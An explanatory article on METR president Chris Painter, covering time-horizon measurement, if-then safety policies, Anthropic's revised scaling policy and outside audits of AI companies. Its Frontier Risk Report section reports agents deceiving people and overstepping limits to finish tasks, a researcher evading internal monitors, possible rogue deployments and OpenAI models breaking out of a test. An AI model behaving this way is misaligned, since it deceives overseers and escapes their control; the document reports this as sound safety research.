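# Chris Painter's policy work at METR

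## Chris Painter's career and what METR measures

Chris Painter is the president of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, pronounced "meter"), a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI systems and assesses the risk that their developers will lose control of them. METR is best known for a chart showing the length of computer tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks would take a skilled person, and how fast that length is growing. Painter works more on how companies and governments respond to such measurements than on making them.

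On its staff page, METR describes Painter as leading its work with governments and AI companies. He has also helped shape the frontier safety policies those companies publish, which state what dangerous abilities a company tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. He works to expand outside assessment, in which an organization not owned by the developer examines the developer's models or safety practices. As part of his government work, he testified in the US Senate in September 2026.

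Before METR, Painter was a Technology and National Security Fellow at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the US Defense Department's hub for adopting AI. Before that, he worked on uses of machine learning in medicine and biotechnology. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank on defense and foreign policy, also lists him as an adjunct senior fellow in its technology program. He is not the Christopher Painter who was the State Department's cyber coordinator, though the two are easy to confuse because some event pages print his first name in full.

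Painter was METR's policy director by February 2025. He held that title when he explained his team's role in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (2025). METR's researchers develop tests for dangerous capabilities, and the policy team works on thresholds, meaning the test results that should oblige a company to tighten its security. TIME magazine still called him director of policy a year later, in a report that Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) excerpted around February 25, 2026. American Compass's podcast episode *Measuring Machine Intelligence with Chris Painter* (2026) introduced him as president on April 17, so his title changed in the roughly seven weeks between. He held both the METR and the CNAS posts in August, when he discussed AI agents that had "gone rogue" on the technology podcast Hard Fork, according to CNAS's *The White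 House's Secret AI Rules + the State of Model Alignment* (2026).

### From ARC Evals to METR

METR began as ARC Evals, the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. The team tested large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to give early warning of dangerous abilities. In a document from those years, *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee*, the team accepted that its experiments could do harm without proper supervision, and that publishing its methods in full could help others build the capabilities it was testing for. The committee was set up to hold the team to account. In December 2023 the team separated from the Alignment Research Center and became an independent nonprofit under the name METR.

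METR's stated mission is now to find and publish evidence about what advanced AI systems can do, what risks follow and how well countermeasures work, "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes." Its main concern is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and the developers cannot reliably stop them. METR argues that nobody can say exactly when or how this might happen, and that once the danger is obvious, events could move too fast for anyone to respond. It therefore wants early warnings backed by evidence, and independent institutions able to verify what developers are doing to reduce risk.

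For most of its history, METR measured only the capabilities of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer over many steps with little human direction. More recently, it has also studied whether agents might do things no human intended, and whether anyone would detect and contain them. According to a footnote on its website, METR used to list the discovery of new cybersecurity exploits among the things AI would probably be able to do one day, but has since removed it because AI systems can now do it.

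Beth Barnes, who founded METR, is listed among the last two authors on *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), the paper that introduced the chart. Machine-learning papers usually reserve those positions for senior researchers. She also contributed to the newest measurements, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Painter is one of many names in the middle of the first paper's author list and does not appear on the second's. Author lists are a rough guide to who does what, but these fit the official description of his job, which is outward-facing.

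METR issues many of its documents under its own name. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, names no individual author. Such a document is evidence of the organization's position. Painter's own views are in what he has signed or said, such as talks, interviews and testimony. He may well have contributed to the unsigned documents, but that alone is not enough to attribute any particular sentence in them to him.

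### How METR computes a time horizon

The quantity on the chart is the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a later version of the March 2025 paper, defines it as the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate. For o3, an OpenAI model of spring 2025, it was around 110 minutes. The procedure, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets it out, runs like this:

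1. METR assembles more than a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which a computer can score automatically.
2. It pays skilled people to do them as quickly as they can. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable timings, it falls back on expert estimates or on times from its own quality checks.
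3. It connects the model to software that lets it use tools, and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers then look for runs in which the model earned its score by cheating, and correct those scores.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
5. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic one, an S-shape that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. If *t* is the human time for a task, *h* the model's time horizon and *β* a number for how steeply the curve falls, the chance of success is

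*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is one half, whatever the steepness. For example, a hypothetical model with a two-hour horizon and a *β* of 1 would have a 50% chance of completing a two-hour task, an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour task. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which would be 30 minutes for this model. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could then spoil the result.

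METR repeats this for each model, plots the horizons against release dates and fits a trend. An exponential curve fits far better than a straight line, so METR expresses progress as a doubling time.

### The figures of November 2026

By January 2026, current models could do nearly everything in METR's task collection, and METR (2026) said it was working to raise the limit on the abilities it could measure. Painter also discussed this problem when he recorded the American Compass podcast in April with Oren Cass, founder of the conservative policy group that produces it. According to American Compass, they discussed the time horizon as a measure of autonomy, the difficulty of evaluating alignment and the risk of sabotage, and constraints from computing power and organizational bottlenecks. They also considered what it will look like when AI systems contribute more to their own development and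 their capabilities exceed people's ability to measure them. Three weeks later, METR added a notice to its chart saying that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

The November update used new and harder tasks. On the tasks with checkable answers, Kinniment and colleagues found that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows roughly tenfold a year, much faster than earlier estimates implied.

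| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth over one year |
|---|---|---|
| *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, trend since 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| METR, January 2026, trend since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
| METR, January 2026, trend since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

Some of the difference between the rows may come from the tasks rather than the models. When METR revised its task collection in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Even at the slower of those two rates, the horizon grows four to five times longer in a year. If the November rate held, a horizon of 27 hours would grow to about 270 hours by late 2027, or nearly seven working weeks. The rate probably matters more than the level for someone in Painter's job, because at that rate,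 if a government took a year to write a rule, the horizon would be ten times longer when it finished than when it began.

### What the number does not mean

METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, expressed as the time those tasks take people. "A measure of autonomy" is a natural description, but it can wrongly suggest that a model with a 27-hour horizon can work unattended for 27 hours, a misreading METR takes care to correct. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also does not count a batch of small tasks as one long task, so it treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

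The 50% success rate at a model's time horizon is an average over tasks it reliably completes, tasks it reliably fails and tasks on which its results vary. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

The comparison is with a competent person new to the project, whom METR suggests thinking of as a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who knew the code would often be much quicker. This is one reason an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can do a professional's day of work. Another is that most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. Horizons also vary by subject. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported that horizons in mathematics were close to those in software,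 but those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of the models' poor visual perception. For making coffee in the real world, the horizon of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet was about two minutes.

The level is uncertain even within software. METR's note put the historical error at about a factor of two in each direction, and larger for the newest models. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, an outside check posted on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found similar uncertainty after allowing for errors in the human timings. If those timings were off by as much as individual people differ from one another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a model measured at 27 hours could really be anywhere from about 12 to 62. Including the people who tried a task and failed, whom METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

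The doubling time was much steadier and moved by less than 10% in every variant. This is because if all the human times are wrong by the same proportion, every model's horizon shifts by that proportion and the slope of the trend stays the same. The slope would change if the error grew or shrank with the length of the task, as it might if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data from METR.

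The harder dispute is whether the trend holds beyond test tasks at all. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared it with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on how AI performs in their own daily work. At an 80% success rate, the horizons he inferred for comparable models on METR's scale were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. A gap is unsurprising given METR's caveats about tidy tasks. Naam's more serious point is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. That record covers only four months at one company, but if the pattern lasts, the tenfold yearly growth describes a kind of task that is becoming less representative of real work.

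METR's own November results partly support the objection. The update included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But Kinniment and colleagues also found the models improving on hard-to-score work. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, works best where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was right.

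## Safety policies that tie safeguards to tested capabilities

Most frontier safety policies are based on if-then commitments, promises of the form "if a model can do X, we will first have safeguard Y in place." METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Painter's team has since advised many companies on writing their own versions.

### How a policy works

A developer starts with a threat, such as a terrorist group using a model to make a biological weapon. It sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model would make that threat much more serious. It tests its models against the threshold, with a margin so that it gets a warning before a model reaches it. It also lists the safeguards required at the threshold and decides what to do if they aren't ready.

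The following example is invented. Northgate AI, a company that does not exist, writes its policy in five steps:

1. It names a threat: someone with no hacking skills uses a Northgate model to shut down a city's water supply.
2. It sets a threshold. Its engineers build replicas of 20 water utilities' computer networks. A model that can take over 10 of them, with only a novice giving instructions, needs stronger safeguards.
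3. It adds a margin by treating 4 networks as a warning. It repeats the test every six months, or sooner if it has scaled up its training fourfold. Testers use a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests, because an attacker might find a way around the refusals.
4. It lists the safeguards. Filters must block attacks even when experts try to evade them. Security must be good enough to stop criminal gangs from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
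5. It decides what happens if they are late. Without the filters, Northgate will not release the model. Without the security, it will stop training more capable ones.

Northgate's first model takes over 1 network. The second takes over 5, so the company starts building filters and hiring security engineers. The third takes over 11. By then the filters work, but the security upgrade is four months late, so Northgate secures the weights as well as it can and doesn't train a stronger model until the upgrade is finished.

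Filters protect only the copy of the model that the company runs. A thief with the weights could run another copy without the filters, so the company also needs security to prevent theft. The tests matter most because the company uses their results to decide when to start work on these safeguards. If Northgate had tested a version that refused half the requests, its second model might have scored 3, and nobody would have started on the security in time.

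Setting the margin is hard. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold margin between its current models and a threshold. According to the change log in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company dropped that figure in October 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to show how large the margin should be.

### From one policy to twelve

METR, then called ARC Evals, set out the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). The post credits the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content and thanks Painter and Holden Karnofsky for help with framing and language.

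METR hoped the policies would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry. A company would agree in advance to stop only if dangerous abilities appeared, and only until it could handle them. This works only if the tests are accurate, and METR warned that they might miss early signs of danger or constantly raise false alarms.

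Another problem was that careful companies might slow down while reckless ones rushed ahead. METR suggested an escape clause that would let a company keep going if it thought the risk from other developers was unacceptably high and had exhausted its other options, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But the company would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own work was no longer safe. METR did not expect voluntary promises to be enough, and in October 2023 it edited the post after readers worried that it was offering such promises as a substitute for regulation.

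Anthropic published the first such policy on September 19, 2023, a week before METR's post. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said that perhaps the policy's most notable feature was a commitment to pause scaling or delay releases whenever the company's safety procedures fell behind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later.

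METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies. By the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), published that December, there were twelve. METR looked for nine components:

| Component | Companies with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | None |
| Oversight of whether the company follows the policy | 12 | None |
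| A process for updating the policy | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| A schedule for testing | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

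Only six companies had all nine components: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. The components that every company shared were the easiest to promise. The gaps were in the components that constrain a company, which are the threshold, the thorough test and the duty to stop.

The same component could also mean different things in different policies. Microsoft wrote that it would pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate. OpenAI left final decisions to its leadership, including whether to accept any remaining risk. xAI used numerical limits, some loose enough that it would release a model that was dishonest on just under half the questions in an honesty test. Most companies covered biological weapons and cyberattacks, but only six of the twelve covered the automation of AI research. Cohere concentrated on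 harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs.

When METR compiled *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six companies that had signed the Seoul commitments, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, still had not published a framework. Governments have since made some of these commitments compulsory, and large developers in California must now publish a framework by law. Anthropic, the first company to publish a framework, later made the biggest change to its own.

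### Why the highest security level is hard to promise

A year before that change, in February 2025, Painter gave a talk on if-then commitments at an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit. As he described these policies, a developer identifies abilities that could appear in its models and that it would be unprepared to handle and secure today. It then plans which protections it will need, and by when.

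Painter thought if-then commitments helped with two problems. The first is that arguments about AI policy often stem from different hunches about how fast the technology will advance. With an if-then commitment, people who disagree about that can still agree on what to do in each case. The second is that company leaders can see safety and security as nice to have but unrelated to the product. Painter said companies hire and spend more on safeguards once missing ones could delay their next model. He was speaking from his experience advising companies, but Anthropic later reported the same effect on its own work.

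Many policies take their security levels from a report on protecting model weights by RAND, a research organization. The lower levels correspond to ordinary commercial practice. Level 3, or SL3, should stop hacking groups without state backing, and the levels above it are meant to defend against states. In Painter's examples, a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon would need reliable refusals and enough security to prevent theft. A model that could automate AI research might need protection against states, or strong arguments that its developer could control it. Painter had come to worry more about automated research than about models copying themselves across the internet, an early concern in these policies. If AI can improve itself, a company can no longer be confident that the AI will lack other dangerous abilities.

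Promises of security against a determined state are hard to write, partly because nobody is sure companies can keep them. Painter noted a debate over whether a company can keep such an attacker out at all, or for how long. Staffing is also a problem for small developers. Some companies reach the frontier with fewer than 30 people, and someone had told him that meeting the security requirements might mean halting research and putting the whole team on security.

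It was also becoming harder to tell whether a model had reached a threshold. Companies were mostly arguing that their models were safe because they weren't capable enough to be dangerous, and that argument requires tests the models fail. METR had spent months building research tasks that would take people eight hours, and models already did about as well on them as people did in their first two hours. Painter suggested looking at how companies used models internally, and preparing for a time when safety would depend on monitoring and control. He feared that companies would instead make "half-spirited efforts" to show that their models lacked abilities they had.

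After the Chinese developer DeepSeek's recent advances, people were asking Painter what a company should do if competitors already had dangerous models and stopping would not make the world safer. He thought the escape clause needed much more detail on what a company would owe the public and the government in that situation. When someone in the audience asked how likely it was, he gave no number but thought it "quite likely" that developers would feel pressure to cross their own red lines. He most wanted to avoid companies pretending that they were still managing the risk. If several of them openly admitted breaking limits they wished everyone had to follow, governments might impose those limits on all of them.

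### Version 3 of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which replaced it on February 24, 2026, omits that language. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

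Those recommendations now include security at roughly RAND's level 4, which is meant to stop theft by states. Anthropic also stopped specifying AI Safety Levels (ASLs), its numbered sets of safeguards, for future models. It kept its existing ASL-3 protections, which mainly guard against people with basic technical training using its models to make chemical or biological weapons.

Anthropic added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists public goals that the company will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. It also added Risk Reports, due every three to six months, in which it assesses the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally. Outsiders must review these reports in certain cases. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as risky, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body,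 must approve the report.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that can greatly speed up AI research. One is when it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The other is when it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that argument and Anthropic's own safeguards are weaker. Anthropic needs to know a lot about other companies to tell whether either situation applies, and it concedes that it often won't have enough information.

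Anthropic (2026) said it made the change partly because government action had been slow and one company could not meet the highest requirements alone. RAND describes its top security level, SL5, as "currently not possible." The thresholds had also turned out to be much more ambiguous than Anthropic expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

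Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. In April it added that it would "strongly consider pausing" even outside the two situations above, though it did not promise to pause. It has also rewritten the threshold for automated AI research twice. In February the test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. By July, Anthropic would count the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly included automation. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, for a combined gain of 9 times, so a year at double speed would bring 81 times (9 × 9). This second test would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed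 it enough to keep the overall pace the same. Anthropic is having the trouble Painter described, because it has to keep rewriting the threshold as its models approach it.

### Reactions to the change

Painter had read a draft of the new policy with Anthropic's permission, and he gave TIME a mixed assessment. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge in the wake of the Pentagon's pressure campaign* quoted his praise for "the emphasis on transparent risk reporting and publicly verifiable safety roadmaps." But he took the change as a sign that Anthropic believed it had to go into "triage mode," because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with what models could do. He saw this as more evidence that society was unprepared for the catastrophic risks AI might pose. He was also concerned about a "frog-boiling" effect. Under the old policy, development could be temporarily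 halted when a model's abilities crossed a set threshold. Without such thresholds, the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

His approval fits what he had asked for in his talk, because Anthropic had stated the rules it wanted everyone to follow and admitted that it might not follow them if others didn't.

Karnofsky, whom METR had thanked alongside Painter in 2023, now worked at Anthropic and had led the rewrite. He defended it as the right decision on the merits, not a reluctant concession. He argued that companies know too little about the future to write good binding promises years ahead, and that the old promises were distorting Anthropic's judgment. Declaring that a model had crossed the next threshold might force the company to stop development, he said, so it was under enormous pressure to find that the model had not. He thought goals worked best when ambitious but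 achievable. In his view, protecting models against misuse for weapons had been achievable, but Anthropic could not achieve security against states in the time it expected to have unless it more or less stopped developing AI.

Karnofsky also addressed the worry about frog-boiling, though not in reply to Painter. He expected a long period in which a company could not show that its models were safe but could not convince anyone else that they were dangerous. If it paused alone then, others would think it was raising a false alarm, and its competitors would benefit. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether the old tripwire would have alarmed anyone outside the company. Anthropic's experience with biological risk supports Karnofsky, but it is a single case, and no leading developer has tried a long pause.

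Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, came closer to Painter's view in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which gives their personal opinions. They thought a pause would have credibly signaled danger, and that a report admitting high risk while defending a release would not get the same reaction. Their first response to the new policy was rather negative, but they became more positive because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and because an honest statement of its limits seemed better than a promise it would not keep. They also valued the reports on internal models, which no other leading company produced in a structured way. Their main reservation was that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

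They pointed out that the old promise had always allowed exceptions. Anthropic's first policy limited these to an "extreme emergency," but from the second version on, the company could lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent ones. Until 2026, Anthropic started with strong future safeguards and could weaken them if others did not match them, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do or if it has a clear lead. It made this change before any emergency, since by its own account the situation it feared had "not yet arisen."

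In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accused Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on. He credited the company for admitting this in advance, and he didn't think it should pause merely because it had once said it would. But he argued that it should still lose some trust, because only public anger had ever enforced the commitments. He quoted Anthropic employee Evan Hubinger, who had earlier told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear." Another employee, Drake Thomas, supported the new policy but conceded that many staff had made the old commitments sound much more binding than they turned out to be. Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, but Thomas's admission makes it hard to dismiss the charge as a misreading by outsiders.

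Mowshowitz extended the criticism to METR. He wrote that much of the case for supporting groups that test models was that their tests could trigger if-then commitments, and he concluded that such commitments do not work. His conclusion overstates what happened at Anthropic. In May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer rule out that a model had reached the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, it put the ASL-3 safeguards in place as promised. Those safeguards were a reasonable burden, but Anthropic gave up the promise for the higher levels, where keeping it might have meant stopping development.

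## Assessment of AI developers by outsiders

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy relies less on promises and more on the company's own reports about the risk from its models. Outsiders can check very little of those reports. Outside testers have mostly had access similar to customers', shortly before a model's release, so they learn little about how the company uses the model internally.

In January 2025, according to METR's *Updates*, METR argued that models can be dangerous before release, so testing them just before release does not adequately manage the risk. Developers increasingly use their most capable models for their own coding and research. A test at release comes too late if a model has already tampered with that work or a thief has already copied its weights. In his talk a month later, Painter suggested looking at how companies use models internally.

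### What a full audit would involve

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed a profession of AI auditors, comparable to the accountants who examine companies' finances. Painter and two METR colleagues are among the 48 authors. Each contributed to at least one section, but according to the paper, authors do not necessarily endorse every claim, so the proposal may not reflect Painter's exact views.

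The case for auditors is that publishing more information would not be enough, because some details of a company's safety work would help criminals or competitors and others take an expert to interpret. An auditor could see the confidential material and publish a conclusion that everyone else could use.

Auditors would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse of AI, unintended behavior by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. For each, they would check whether the company's claims are true and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, because a model that passes every test can still do harm if the company's security is poor or its managers ignore warnings. This could require interviews with staff and access to the inner workings of models, training methods, records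 of how the company divides its computing power, and minutes of decisions.

Audits also differ in how much they can establish. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | What it involves | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The most thorough outside assessments as of January 2026 | A starting point for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's word, and a view of the whole company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
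| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted than at AAL-2 | Research and early trials, because it is not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out serious deception by the company | Research and early trials, because it is not yet feasible |

Suppose Northgate AI, the invented company from the previous section, announces that it monitors everything its AI agents do. At a low level of assurance, auditors might read Northgate's description of the monitoring and try the model themselves. At a higher level, they would choose which records to inspect, interview the staff who handle alerts and look for agents running outside the system. At the highest level, they would have to establish that Northgate had not staged what they saw, which nobody can yet do at a real AI company.

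Because AI systems change often, an audit can be out of date within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse when those conditions change. They also want a body that audits the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. It would be modeled on the board that oversees the firms that audit US public companies.

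### The first Frontier Risk Report

In November 2025, METR set itself the narrower goal of regularly assessing whether the AI industry as a whole poses a significant near-term risk of losing control of its systems (METR, 2025). In May 2026, it published the first result, the Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, giving METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information, such as how they used those models in their own work. METR could also read the models' chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which collects METR's posts about the project, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which confidential evidence METR could disclose.

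METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes the evidence on whether AI agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm on purpose. To assess the means, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. When progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

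To assess motive, METR gathered incidents from public documents, private reports by the companies and its own tests. It rated each by how far the agent had knowingly gone beyond what the user wanted and how much it had done to hide this. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits in order to finish, or to look as if they had. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The agents seemed to be cheating to finish their tasks rather than plotting against their developers.

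Opportunity depended on the companies' monitoring, which caught many instances of harmful behavior. But its quality varied, and a capable adversary could sometimes fool it or switch it off. One METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI and defeated the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered notes and brainstorming. Current models have to do their hardest thinking in text that a monitor can read, so METR concluded that they would find it very hard to do the same.

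METR's main finding was that agents in these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, its term for a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

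The reassuring half of this finding assumes that the company suspects something and investigates. METR's confidence in monitoring was also based partly on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible, which an auditor working at the highest assurance level would have to verify independently. The finding also covers only two months. By July, METR was helping to investigate an incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

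### Evaluators inside the companies

The researcher at Anthropic was doing what people in the field now call an embedded assessment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) describes how such assessments should work. Its eight authors are from the Centre for the Governance of AI and three other institutions, and none is from METR. They propose giving outside evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work, usually in the company's offices. Inspectors already work on site at nuclear plants, banks and meat processors.

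Evaluators embedded at an AI company can quickly follow up on an odd result, while those who receive only documents see just what the company thought to include. Working on site can also be safer for the company, because sensitive data can stay on its premises. But evaluators may come across trade secrets unrelated to their work, and companies may worry about what the evaluators will find. The evaluator's own security also matters. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

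The trials before September were small. The one researcher METR sent to Anthropic tested only some of the company's monitoring. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had six days on site at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they relied on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis. Even so, METR's researcher found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. In work published in October, one person each from METR and Redwood spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring and also found new vulnerabilities.

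Charnock and colleagues want continuous assessments that cover how a company monitors its internal agents, how it limits what those agents can do, and whether its models behave as intended. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive information under narrow rules, but not a finding merely because it was unflattering. Serious or unresolved problems would go to the board and, in the worst cases, eventually to the government.

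In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators regardless of what its competitors did. Sam Altman of OpenAI then made a similar commitment. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. Akinai Kanehiro (2026) reported on a Japanese news site that the METR team has six members, with company hardware and office space, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

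The new arrangement is a real change from the earlier terms. On October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, but they had agreed to the work before the new arrangement and had seen only Anthropic's internal report.

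METR set out its current approach to risk assessment in October. In its first major assessment after that, Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. METR could disclose that there had been redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on them. Such disclosure gives readers the warning that Charnock and colleagues ask for, but Anthropic's right to redact was broader than they recommend.

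### What Anthropic redacted

In an assessment published on November 5, 2026, METR tried to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. The team also saw data on training, computing power, staffing and the performance of unreleased models.

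METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and it saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

METR could freely share its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and cautioned that much of the redacted material was open to more than one interpretation.

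The public evidence is weaker than the headline suggests. Lorica notes that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and that including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Readers have to trust that the hidden evidence supports METR's estimate of about 2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took METR to be implying that its full case was stronger than the one it could publish. That may well be right, but nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check.

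The access revealed how close Anthropic's estimate of its speedup from AI was to double, which the public report had obscured. In that report, from August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with the private version that METR read. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

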